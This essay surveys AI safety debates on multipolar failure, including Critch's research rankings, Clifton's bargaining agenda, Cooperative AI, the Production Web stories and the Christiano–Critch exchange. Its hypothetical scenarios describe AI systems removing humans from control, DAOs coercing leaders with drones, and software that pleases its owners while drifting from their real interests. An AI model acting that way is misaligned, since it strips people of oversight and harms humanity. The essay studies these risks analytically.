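Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, came closer to the multipolar concern than the review suggests. Their main example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its objective covers only cleaning. In a short passage on multi-agent approaches, they wrote that avoiding side effects is a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, and that ideally the robot would understand everyone else's interests and not harm them. They also noted that a robot crudely penalized for any change to its surroundings would try to stop other agents from changing anything. But the main method they suggested involves one human and one machine, and later work on side effects stayed just as narrow. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects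 due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) lists multi-agent settings as an open problem because existing research had considered only a single agent's actions.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed training a model to predict a user's feedback and then using its predictions to reward an AI agent. The paper was deliberately limited to one agent and one user. It left out the questions of whose preferences should count and how to combine them, "despite their obvious importance". David Krueger later wrote ARCHES with Critch.

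Even this paper has some multi-agent content. When a task is too complex for the user to judge, agents trained earlier help evaluate the next one, so one person relies on several systems. Leike and colleagues also wanted aligned agents to cost no more and perform no worse than others, so that nobody would have a reason to build unaligned ones. This requirement makes sense only if developers compete. Researchers call any extra cost or loss of performance from alignment the *alignment tax*.

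Calling the safety researchers "blind" is therefore too strong, and it would be even less accurate for AI research as a whole, which has studied groups of interacting programs since the 1970s. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) identified a different gap in machine learning, which had paid plenty of attention to opponents but less to parties who could all gain by cooperating. The paper used keywords to sort publications roughly by topic and looked at which multi-agent research each field cites. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, about 10 to 15 per cent of these citations went to work on situations of pure conflict, such as chess, compared with 2 per cent in economics.

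### How Critch scored ten fields

Critch gave his own assessment on 19 November 2020 in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He gave each of ten fields scores out of 10 for how much new work in it would help prevent an existential catastrophe, how much a researcher would learn from it, how neglected it was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He called the scores entirely subjective. The helpfulness score takes possible harm into account, since other people can use the results for their own purposes.

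The table uses the ARCHES labels for the number of human stakeholders and AI systems, with "zero" for research that involves no human stakeholder.

| Field and its aim | Type | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability: holding people and institutions responsible for what AI does | Multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Interpretability: making an AI system's reasoning understandable | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 6 |
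| Computational social choice: turning individual preferences into group decisions | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Human-robot interaction: designing how people and machines work together | Single/single | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Fairness: making automated decisions fair | Multi/single | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Side-effect minimization: preventing incidental harm | Single/single | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations: the mathematical theory of agents and decisions | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 8 |
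| Multi-agent reinforcement learning: training agents to interact | Zero/multi | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Robustness: keeping AI reliable in unfamiliar conditions | Zero/single | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Preference learning: working out what people want | Single/single | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Critch did not rank research areas solely by whether they involved many systems. Interpretability shares first place, although it usually involves one person and one system. Multi-agent reinforcement learning is near the bottom because Critch expected companies to use it mainly to run fleets of fast-moving machines.

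The top fields could all help people govern AI. Critch thought technical research could do the most good by preparing for *governance demands*, meaning social and political pressure for AI to have, or avoid, some large-scale effect. Suppose the public wants companies to explain their systems' decisions. If nobody knows how, a company can say the demand is impossible to meet, and legislators may give up. That excuse is weaker if researchers have already published a method that works.

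Critch argued for accountability research by comparing technology companies with the drug industry. A company that develops viruses must be certified, follow standard safety procedures and accept outside audits. In 2020 no comparable public rules covered what a technology company built in its own laboratory. Interpretability could help rival companies and countries check each other's systems, which would make treaties easier to agree on. Critch also expected aligned AI to make society so fast and complicated that algorithms would have to help govern other algorithms. He wanted people to work out the principles beforehand through social choice research, because otherwise they could not tell whether an AI's answers were reasonable.

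Critch's middling score for side-effect research reflects its focus on accidents. He worried more about harm to outsiders, especially harm from two systems interacting, because courts can more easily punish harm that has one responsible party. Agent foundations scored high for education but low for helpfulness, because anyone could misuse a better understanding of decisions. One lesson he drew from it is that small risks add up at scale. If AI systems carry out a million important operations and each is independently 99.99994 per cent likely to be safe, the chance that all of them are safe is only about 55 per cent.

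Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, doubted that a lack of technical research was holding back governance. Regulators already require makers of diagnostic equipment that contains AI to document how they develop and test it, and can keep a product off the market if the records are poor. Governments could apply the same rules to other powerful AI without new technology. His example suggests that Critch's argument applies only to demands that nobody yet knows how to meet. Another reader, Daniel Filan, added that many demands for regulation are unjust or mainly protect established companies, so researchers should be selective about which ones they help fulfil.

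### Will companies pay for alignment anyway?

Critch gave robustness and preference learning the lowest scores because he expected companies to pay for both. A company struggles to sell a product that fails outside the laboratory or doesn't do what customers want. He thought preference learning was already well supported in 2020 and would not be neglected at all by 2030.

He extended the argument to single/single alignment research in general. If companies need aligned systems to sell them, an additional researcher adds little that the market would not have provided. The extra work would also speed up deployment, as ARCHES had warned, and leave governments less time to negotiate treaties. Critch compared this concern with one he had in 2011, when he became convinced that deep learning would take off and require a lot of alignment work. AI researchers said then that it was too soon to think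 about alignment. He believed alignment researchers were now making the same mistake about how to fit aligned systems into society.

Christiano replied in the comments that Critch seemed to assume companies release a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level. He found it more plausible that they weigh several qualities together, such as reliability and speed. An example, which is not Christiano's, shows why this matters. Suppose a system scores 4 for reliability and 5 for speed, and engineers will raise its speed to 6 next year. Alignment researchers then raise its reliability to 5.

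- If the company requires a combined score of 10, it can release the system this year instead of next year. Customers get the product sooner, but its reliability is 5 and not 4.
- If the company requires a reliability of 5, the research affects only the date, because the system has a reliability of 5 whenever it comes out.

Critch accepted that he was assuming something like the second rule, but he thought reliability influences real decisions so much that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. The evidence since then is mixed. Companies now sell models with very different cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests, so they can't all be waiting for the same high standard. But Critch was right that preference learning would attract commercial money. OpenAI used human feedback to train ChatGPT, released in 2022, with a method that drew on research Christiano had led.

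Christiano also gave what he called a standard argument for working on alignment. AI systems may try to do things that nobody wants, which could be very bad if they are much more competent than people. Giving developers better control over what their systems try to do directly reduces this risk. Critch had described only two ways alignment might help. It could serve as a metaphor for the larger problem, or as a way to govern AI built to make the world safer, a plan he thought amounted to taking over the world. Christiano opposed such takeovers too, but pointed out that aligned AI could also help people negotiate and draft agreements.

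A commenter, Nisan, challenged the claim that the market would provide enough alignment, arguing that companies might do just enough to satisfy an internal review and avoid immediate lawsuits, then deploy systems that were still dangerous. This is a serious gap in Critch's argument, because customers pay to fix the failures they notice, and Christiano's 2019 story is about failures that go unnoticed. Rohin Shah used Critch's own standard to argue against the ranking. He expected most governance demands to be for loosely defined properties, such as fairness or not deceiving people. To meet such a demand, developers must train a system to have the property and ensure that the system retains it in new conditions. These tasks are close to the aims of preference learning and robustness, the two fields Critch ranked last.

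Much of the disagreement was about how large the different risks were. Shah put the chance of an existentially bad failure of intent alignment at 10 per cent if nobody made a special effort for the sake of the long-term future, partly because companies have strong incentives to avoid one. He may have agreed with Critch about the incentives, but he was far more confident that ordinary governance would handle the remaining risks. Vanessa Kosoy listed what the choice between the two kinds of research depends on, including how quickly each would progress anyway, how hard each is, and whether alignment with society has to wait for alignment with individuals. Critch's post did not settle these questions. Another reader suggested that single-system research would look more valuable to someone who expected a fast takeoff, which would restore the unipolar assumption.

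Christiano expected existing institutions to do much of the remaining work. He thought firms and governments could use aligned AI, and AI systems representing individuals could take part in markets and democracies. Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful assistant does not automatically make society healthier and might hasten a destructive outcome.

### A game that two aligned AIs lose

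A version of the prisoner's dilemma shows how that can happen. Two companies each own an AI system that serves its owner perfectly. Each company chooses whether to keep human check-ins, in which a person reviews the AI's important decisions before it acts. The check-ins prevent expensive mistakes but slow the company down. Company A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B keeps check-ins | B drops check-ins |
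|---|---|---|
| **A keeps check-ins** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops check-ins** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its check-ins, A gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping them. If B drops its check-ins, A gets 2 by dropping its own and 1 by keeping them. A therefore does better by dropping its check-ins whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both companies drop them and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping them. Better intent alignment would not help, because an AI that perfectly serves its owner would recommend dropping the check-ins.

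This result depends on the companies having no binding agreement. Suppose they sign a contract under which a court fines either of them 1.5 for dropping its check-ins. Dropping them then yields 2.5 if the rival keeps its own and 0.5 if it doesn't, so keeping them is better in both cases. Any fine above 1 has this effect.

Repeated play can also lead companies to keep their check-ins. Suppose each company keeps its check-ins until the other drops them, and then drops its own for good. A company that drops its check-ins first gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round, so it does better to keep them if the chance of another round is always above 50 per cent. In 2021 Christiano and Critch argued about whether well-aligned AIs would escape such games by bargaining.

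### Threats and bargaining: Clifton's agenda

Work on AI systems that make and keep agreements had begun before Critch published his ranking. In December 2019 Jesse Clifton set out a research agenda for it in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. The centre works to reduce *s-risks*, or risks of suffering on a cosmic scale. In its preface to the agenda, it named threats against altruistic values as possibly one of the largest sources of expected suffering. For example, someone might threaten to cause suffering because other people would give up a lot to prevent it.

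Clifton's term *cooperation failure* covers war, coercion and lasting social dilemmas like the check-in game. These can also happen between people who use narrow but powerful AI tools, so the agenda does not depend on AI systems having ambitions of their own. Its topics are AI strategy and governance, the credibility of promises and threats, peaceful bargaining, current machine learning methods, systems in which humans take part in decisions, and the theory of rational agents.

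Rational parties can end up at war even though a settlement would save them both the cost of fighting. They may not trust each other to keep to it, or each may have private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it. In a part of the agenda that the Effective Altruism Foundation published online, Clifton cited Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, who showed in 2011 that when strength is private but the costs of war are known, a settlement that always prevents war is possible only if those costs are high enough.

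Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the state itself knows which. A strong state beats a weak one 90 per cent of the time and another strong one half the time, so it expects to win 70 per cent of the time overall. If war costs each side 10, a strong state expects to gain 60 by fighting. A weak state would always claim to be strong, so a settlement has to offer both sides at least 60, which is impossible with only 100 to divide. If war costs each side 25, a strong state expects to gain only 45 and will accept an even split. In this model, AI that lowers the cost of war also makes peace harder to arrange.

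Clifton examined Tobias Baumann's proposal for handling coercive threats, called *surrogate goals*. Before anyone threatens it, an AI system adopts an additional goal that its owner does not care about, such as protecting a worthless object. It then responds to threats against the object exactly as it would to threats against something valuable. If the object is slightly easier to threaten, a rational threatener will target it instead. If the system refuses the threatener's demand and the threat is carried out, the owner loses nothing of value.

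In numbers, which are again only an illustration, suppose a threatener demands 10 and will otherwise do damage worth 50. If the target gives in four times out of five, its expected loss is:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18

With a surrogate goal, the damage does the owner no harm, and the owner's expected loss falls to 8. The threatener still expects to collect 8, so it has little reason to object.

This approach has several unsolved problems. The threatener has to believe that the system will act on the surrogate goal, but the goals of advanced AI systems will probably be hard for outsiders to identify. The system must also give in about as often as before. If it gives in less often, the threatener has a reason to go back to the original target, and if it gives in more often, it loses more and may attract more threats. A system might also adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first, and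 so on, making each one easier to threaten and giving away more of its owner's resources.

Later research has made some progress on cases where AI systems can inspect each other. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, summarizes a 2024 result that sufficiently transparent agents have individual incentives to avoid catastrophic bargaining failures. If all the agents adopt the strategies the result describes, each gets at least as much as it would from the trade it likes least.

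Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) that transparency can also have strange effects. If two programs each cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect, both defect, even though they sound friendly. A proof that both will defect would make them defect, and by Löb's theorem, which ARCHES used to produce cooperation, that is enough for such a proof to exist.

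### Cooperative AI

In December 2020 Dafoe and several colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed a field of research called *Cooperative AI*. They called alignment a *vertical* coordination problem, in which a machine should serve a human whose wishes take priority. Cooperative AI is mainly about *horizontal* problems, in which several parties' wishes all count, and it mostly takes those wishes as given. They regarded the two as complementary, while Critch rated further work on the vertical problem as generally unhelpful to existential safety.

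They grouped the abilities that cooperation needs under four headings: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Small changes to the check-in game show why they kept these separate. Suppose a company that drops its check-ins alone gets 2 instead of 4. Each company then prefers to keep its check-ins if its rival does and drop them otherwise. Understanding the rival's interests, or announcing that it will keep the check-ins, may be enough to reach the better outcome. With the original payoffs, neither is enough, because each company would still gain by breaking its word.

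The original game requires a *conditional commitment*, in which Company A binds itself to keep its check-ins if and only if B keeps its own. B then gets 3 by keeping its check-ins and 2 by dropping them, so it keeps them. An unconditional promise would fail because B could drop its check-ins and get 4. Some American states have made a conditional commitment by agreeing to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have agreed to do the same.

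The technical problem is to build commitments that other parties can believe. Contracts, reputations, trusted third parties and secure hardware can all help. Software can carry out a conditional promise automatically, but the other party needs to know that the program it was shown is the one that controls the promiser's decisions. Clifton described the same difficulty with two robots that read each other's code before pressing a button, where a robot could show cooperative code and then press a different button from the one the code specifies.

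When the parties cannot arrange commitments themselves, institutions can change their incentives. For example, a regulator could fine companies that drop their check-ins. Dafoe and colleagues cited the political scientist James Fearon's conjecture that designing such institutions is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

They also warned that the same abilities can do harm. A device that makes promises believable can also make threats believable, and a group that cooperates well can exclude or exploit everyone else. Critch thought the most promising projects in multi-agent reinforcement learning taught separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, because conflict between fleets of machines could hurt bystanders. But he also worried, as ARCHES did, that such machines might cooperate well with one another and leave people out. The check-in game includes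 payoffs only for the two companies, and AI systems that could help them agree to keep human oversight could also help them agree to raise prices.

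## Failures that no single agent causes: Critch's argument of March 2021

In his ranking of November 2020, Critch asked researchers to change what they worked on, but he didn't describe how people might die if they refused. He told several such stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published on 31 March 2021. In each story, AI technology leads to human extinction without any single person, company or machine being the cause. Critch wanted readers to focus less on the characters and more on what he called a *robust agent-agnostic process*, or RAAP, which tends toward the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps.

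### A walk to a restaurant

Critch's first, harmless example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. Some people need to lead and choose the route while others follow, but it makes little difference who leads, and the leaders may change along the way. Critch called this second property agent-agnosticism.

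Someone who wants one member of the group to skip the restaurant may find it easier to persuade everybody to go elsewhere than to persuade that person to leave. Critch thought something similar could be true of AI, where aligning or shutting down a particular system or company would not be enough to stop a dangerous process and might even be harder than changing the structure of society. The example gives less support to the claim that changing society might be easier, because a few people can agree on a new plan in a minute, but the world's companies and governments have no comparable way to talk things over.

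Critch described preventing dangerous RAAPs as a problem of *mechanism design*, the branch of economics that designs rules to lead self-interested parties to a chosen result. He also connected the idea to sociology, where a *field* is a social setting whose structure explains what people do.

### The Production Web

In the first version of Critch's main story, labelled 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing companies turn it into management assistants, which study a firm's cash flow, work and personal relationships and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly. It spreads through nearly every industry, and companies that don't use it fall behind. It replaces managers at many levels, sometimes including the chief executive.

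The most automated companies negotiate faster and handle more deals, so they trade more and more with one another. New manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything join firms in materials, property, construction and utilities. Together they form a *production web*, a network of companies that can operate with no outside input. One member develops an engineering assistant that can also upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

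For a while people do well, because the companies sell them many goods at very low prices. But human-run banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies and leave regulators without a paper trail. Even worried board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Courts can't do much either, because competition law relies on the *consumer welfare standard*, which judges a company's conduct by whether it harms consumers, for example by raising prices, and these companies keep prices low. By the time everyone agrees that the companies threaten human survival, their facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

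Critch then changed the details.

| Version | Companies automate first | Companies automate later | How banks and governments fall behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Engineering | Companies abandon human-run banks, so regulators have little to audit |
| 1b | Engineering | Management | As in 1a |
| 1c | Management | Engineering | Banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies |

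In version 1b, engineers let a coding assistant run their projects, some companies use it to create negotiation software, and one company later builds a program that decides what the coding assistants should make next. In version 1c, countries with loose rules boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. In all three stories, automation increases and human control decreases until nobody is left.

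Critch wrote that readers who find these stories easy to imagine probably do so because they find the market forces behind them realistic. That may be so, but one author wrote all three stories, so they do not count as three separate pieces of evidence. They illustrate the concept but do not show that real economies behave this way.

Version 1c fills part of a gap in the ARCHES account of economic displacement, which didn't explain why governments couldn't close the companies. Some people in the story ask officials to do that. The officials find that it would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them to survive, so they do nothing. The story still doesn't explain how the companies became strong enough to make such a war hard to win.

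### Faster versions and flash wars

Version 1d takes little more than a year. A fictional company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency and releases free automated bargaining software to encourage its use. Developers use the software to build *decentralized autonomous organizations* (DAOs), which here are programs that look for business deals online, arrange them by email and take a share of the profits. There are five DAOs by day 30 and dozens by day 60. They buy computing power to improve their bargaining, and by day 90 many of them can predict very reliably how human institutions will behave. Some run anonymous news sites that leak true information about companies in ways that make the companies more willing to deal with DAOs. By day 150 the DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company.

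The DAOs are also popular. One that has done well on the stock market buys up property companies and gives away solar-powered houses, 10,000 a day at first and 100,000 by the end of the year. Many homeowners, who might otherwise resent falling house prices, get free cars and yachts. Early in the second year, a DAO brokers worldwide nuclear disarmament, using lethal drones to pressure some of the leaders. Three DAOs then start to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. If none ran out, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. The three DAOs divide the planet between them to avoid fighting, and people die out, as in the slower versions of the story.

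The fast version is the least convincing example of an agent-agnostic process. Its drones that intimidate heads of state and news sites that manage public opinion make it look like the older story of a machine takeover, except with several machines. Critch argued that several agents would probably be trading or fighting even if events moved quickly. He accepted that a singleton could also build self-copying factories, but thought rivals were more likely to, because competition selects for whoever produces fastest. A reader pointed out one advantage of the fast version, which is that it gives governments few chances to intervene, whereas the slow versions require them to pass up such chances for years.

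In Critch's flash-war stories, two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, each hoping to deter an attack. In the first version, each country sets its system to retaliate automatically by annihilating the enemy and its allies. In the second, people watch the system's output and have public instructions to retaliate if it reports an attack. In both versions, one country's system malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone.

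More reliable detectors would make such a war less likely, and Critch agreed that people could reasonably call the war an accident. But the malfunction is fatal only because both countries deter major threats with major threats. That condition is the same in both versions, and Critch noted that Zwetsloot and Dafoe might call it a structural risk.

History suggests the difference between the two versions can matter more than Critch allowed. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged this to be a false alarm and reported it as one. Another officer might have decided differently. If one sceptical person can interrupt a process, it isn't fully agent-agnostic. Critch did think wars fought slowly leave more time for peacemakers, though he also imagined two sides reluctantly building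 lethal robots until no people are left.

### Why closing one company might not help

Critch thought that a robust process probably has a *control loop*, which is feedback that keeps it on course, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. In the Production Web, the loop is competitive pressure. Faster ways of producing things expand, and slower ones, including those that rely on people, disappear. This happens whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether banks automate themselves or lose their business to automated rivals. Someone who identifies the loop can therefore predict that machines will replace people without knowing which company will do it or when.

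A simple model, which is an illustration and not Critch's, shows how this could work. Suppose automated firms start with 1 per cent of an economy and grow by 50 per cent a year, while human-run firms grow by 5 per cent. Each year the ratio of automated to human-run business rises by a factor of 1.50/1.05, or about 1.43. Automated firms reach half the economy after:

ln 99 / ln 1.43 ≈ 13 years

If a government closes half of the automated firms at the start, the remaining firms reach the same point about two years later, whichever half it closes. If a rule instead cuts the growth of automated firms to 10 per cent a year, they take about 99 years. If the rule removes their advantage entirely, they stay at 1 per cent. The model can't establish that real companies are in this position, because it assumes the advantage and ignores everything else that affects growth, but it shows why Critch was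 more interested in the pressure than in any one company.

Critch described the outcome of a slow story in two ways. In the *agent-focused* description, many agents would together destroy humanity, each playing a significant part but none being primarily responsible. This suggests ensuring that every agent has a strong enough preference against human marginalization and extinction. In the *agent-agnostic* description, competitive pressure to produce would lead to processes that first removed people from control and then caused their extinction. This suggests reducing the pressure to a tolerable level and introducing more cooperative ways for companies to interact.

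Critch compared the two descriptions to chemistry and biology, which both describe the human body without contradicting each other. He thought both remedies were valuable and arguably necessary. For the second, researchers still had to work out how much pressure is tolerable in a given industry, and what the companies and other parties would need to see before they accepted a new arrangement as more cooperative. Several readers thought the first remedy alone would be enough, because the AI systems in the stories seemed misaligned in the ordinary sense.

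Not every RAAP is harmful. In 2019 Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed something like a market in which organizations compete to find better ways of regulating AI. Critch supported the idea as an attempt to start a RAAP that would protect society. Regulation could then keep improving even if one regulator failed.

### How to recognize a RAAP

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* does not formally define a RAAP or give a way to measure one. Critch sketched how someone might treat a RAAP as an agent, but he advised readers against it because he thought it would cause confusion.

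A usable definition of a robust process would have to specify how large a disturbance the process must survive, how quickly it must recover, and how similar two outcomes must be to count as the same. The last is the hardest to specify, since almost any process looks robust if the outcome is vague enough. For example, predicting that an economy will become more automated is much easier than predicting that it will stop needing people. Critch also wondered whether "resilient" would be a better word than "robust", and a reader agreed, because in everyday language a robust thing is hard to change, while a resilient one changes and then recovers.

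The two properties suggest tests. If a process is robust, a participant who leaves it should come back or be replaced. Researchers could check whether companies that promised to keep people in certain jobs broke the promise, lost business to rivals, or prospered. If a process is agent-agnostic, the same outcome should follow when different parties take the steps in a different order, so researchers could compare industries that automated engineering first with industries that automated management first. They should also be able to find the control loop, for instance by showing that investors or customers leave slower firms.

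Evidence against the claim would include a company that refused to automate and persuaded its rivals to do the same, or a single regulator whose decision permanently changed an industry. Researchers would need to look for such cases deliberately, because a process that somebody stopped early is easy to overlook. A reader asked Critch for a study of one RAAP, covering its cause, the empirical evidence for it and its effect on different risk scenarios. Such a study would strengthen his argument more than another version of the Production Web would.

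### Predecessors, and a complaint about technical researchers

Critch listed earlier successes of this kind of reasoning, including the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, Alexander's essays on Moloch and the ascended economy, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work on structural risk. In 2018 Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger had briefly described an ascended economy as something that market forces create without any agent behind it. Critch also included *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky's book about how societies get stuck with arrangements that serve them badly. Yudkowsky had done more than almost anyone to establish the single-AI picture, so the two ways of thinking were never entirely separate.

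Policy research from 2020 complicates Critch's stories. It found that companies have sometimes raced to the top or the middle on safety as well as to the bottom, and that competition works differently in different industries. The pressure in the Production Web therefore depends on what customers, insurers and regulators reward, as well as on competition.

The other is a scenario that Katja Grace published in 2020, which Critch added after a reader suggested it. Business owners like Bob use AI systems to plan their strategy, and the systems eventually put all the resources in the universe into thriving twenty-first-century businesses. Bob knowingly prefers this to a long and glorious human future in which his business does less well. Grace asked whether the result was misuse by Bob, misalignment of the AI, or an accident by the legislators who let Bob decide. She answered that it took both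 Bob and the AI, and that this is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future. Her scenario makes Critch's point with fewer assumptions than the Production Web, because it requires only a customer who gets what he wants at everyone else's expense, without secret dealings or defended factories.

Critch thought that researchers in the humanities and social sciences had found most of the risks from agent-agnostic processes, and he worried that technical researchers concerned with extinction gave these risks too little attention. Many other AI researchers studied such processes. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, for example, they examined how groups of agents form alliances, develop languages or exhaust a shared resource. But few of these researchers worked on extinction. Critch's main example of overlap between the two groups was "Open Problems in Cooperative AI", because Dafoe's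 co-authors came from the multi-agent field.

A reader replied that the complaint was partly undeserved, since many of the successes Critch listed came from the community he was criticizing. Critch agreed that the community had made important contributions, and said he should have asked for more communication between its members and other AI researchers. His narrower complaint still seems fair, because most of the works on his list analyse society or propose policies, and few show engineers how to build an AI system differently.

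### Do companies always choose the fastest option?

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi called Critch's post one of the most important ever written about AI catastrophe, in a review reprinted in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* (2023), a selection of readers' reviews of older posts. He valued it for showing that a disaster doesn't require an agent that takes over the world, which he thought people with his intellectual background easily miss. He credited Drexler with the same insight but found Drexler's report unreadable, and he had everyone he mentored study Critch's post instead. Another reader thought this was the wrong lesson, arguing that the biggest problems do involve agents and that the post distracts people from them.

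When a reader asked Shimi which assumptions he found unconvincing, he named the one behind almost all the scenarios, that a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. He objected that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against a new technology. He expected that Critch could deal with most of these factors by working out the scenarios in more detail.

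The objection weakens the timetable most. In the Production Web, machines replace most of the companies' workers within a few years, which requires automated firms to have a very large advantage and other firms to respond quickly. The direction of change is harder to dispute, since even a small advantage adds up if nothing offsets it. But a slower process gives people more time to offset it, for example with a law that protects firms run by humans. One reply, in Version 1c, is that countries with strict rules fall behind. That reply relies on the same assumption about countries that Shimi questioned about companies, and countries have even more ways to survive while inefficient.

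Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who had helped Critch with the concept, gave it a more economic reading. Commenting as tkgilbert, he wrote that a process is agent-agnostic when roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the major decisions better than particular agents do. He argued that anyone trying to understand a multipolar failure should therefore look at the market's structure, including whether it has monopolies or unions and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators. Gilbert thought such a failure would most likely come through particular kinds of market failure, which might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI companies.

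This reading makes the idea easier to study, because economists already have methods for analysing market structure. It also explains why the consumer welfare standard matters in Critch's story, since a law designed to catch companies that overcharge will miss those that make everything cheap while taking control of what people need.

However, antitrust enforcement usually tries to increase competition, and Critch wanted to reduce competitive pressure. If a government broke one giant AI company into ten rivals, each might have more reason to remove its human managers. Antitrust law can also prevent competitors from agreeing to slow down, since agreements to limit production are often illegal. The new grounds Gilbert had in mind would need to distinguish agreements that keep people in control from agreements that only raise prices.

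### Automated coding in 2026

Of the three slow versions, 1b is closest to what has happened at AI companies so far. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to the securities filing on which Ducellier's article *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) is based. Claude is also the company's product, so Anthropic is using its coding assistant to build better ones, much as companies in the Production Web use their software to upgrade that software.

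The figure measures who writes the code, not who decides what to build. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. In version 1b, the software manages the engineers' projects and later takes over deciding what comes next. A company could reach 100 per cent on Anthropic's measure while people still made every important choice, or stay at 90 per cent while people approved changes they no longer understood.

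The same filing contains evidence of competitive pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A company caught in Critch's control loop would be expected to report this, but so would a company explaining an expensive plan to investors, and securities filings routinely warn about competitors. Companies that automated their coding more slowly and lost business because of it would be stronger evidence.

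Anthropic is far from independent of people. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that the company had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and that its seven founders keep 50.1 per cent of the vote. The cover page of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists a human chief executive and lawyers from two outside firms, and the company cannot sell shares to the public until its registration with a US regulator takes effect. Human ownership alone is a weak safeguard, since the companies in the Production Web also have human boards until late in the story. Anthropic's practical dependence on people is more important. By Mowshowitz's count, it has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, which pays for chips, buildings and electricity that human workers still help to produce.

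A self-sustaining machine economy would have to do all of that work itself, along with mining the metals and repairing the machines, and its companies would have to get most of their revenue from one another. Automated coding could speed up progress towards such an economy by making robots and factory software cheaper to design. But writing software is only one of the jobs involved, and it is unusually easy to automate because a computer can test a program within minutes. A mine or a power station takes years to build, and mistakes there cost much more than a failed software test.

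## Would well-aligned AIs prevent these failures? The exchange of spring 2021

Critch's Production Web ends with automated companies destroying the people who own them. In the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Vanessa Kosoy objected that this looked like the familiar alignment problem, since management software that ruins its users isn't serving them. Christiano and Carl Shulman agreed with her, and then argued with Critch about whether the same disasters could happen if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

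Critch said he wasn't asking Christiano to stop working on alignment, but he thought a new researcher like Christiano would do more good by studying interactions among many systems and many owners. Christiano read this as advice to junior researchers and hoped the argument would help them choose what to work on.

Kosoy accepted that a world of many AIs raises technical problems of its own. Systems serving different users might interact in a way that leaves all the users worse off. Aligned systems might also have to compete with unaligned ones already in use, so alignment would have to come with little loss of performance. She suspected that some loss was unavoidable, in which case aligned systems would need a large head start. But she couldn't find these problems in Critch's stories. Critch replied that the first problem was what he had in mind.

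### Is the automated chief executive aligned?

Christiano asked Critch to describe the decisions that one aligned chief executive makes as its company stops benefiting people. He argued that an aligned company would also automate, trade and produce as efficiently as it could, but for its shareholders, and that it would hand over its resources when they asked. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as the machines in the story work to secure electricity. If competition was driving every company towards a result that none of them wanted, it would tell its board. Christiano agreed that competition makes companies produce a lot, but he did not think it determines who gets the proceeds.

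Critch answered with the story behind the check-in game. At first a company's automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board's advice keeps its decisions close to what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to act without them. Even if the software warns that its decisions will then suit the board less well, the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but nobody arranges a deal, and antitrust law may prevent one. Critch considers the software highly aligned because it is following the board's instruction to go faster.

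Christiano called this system clearly misaligned. He argued that software that keeps its owner happy with each decision while drifting further from what the owner really wants is a central example of what alignment research aims to prevent. He would expect it from developers who had made no progress on alignment. A system that takes someone's property and returns it only under daily supervision isn't trying to help that person. But he agreed that alignment doesn't automatically make a system good at bargaining.

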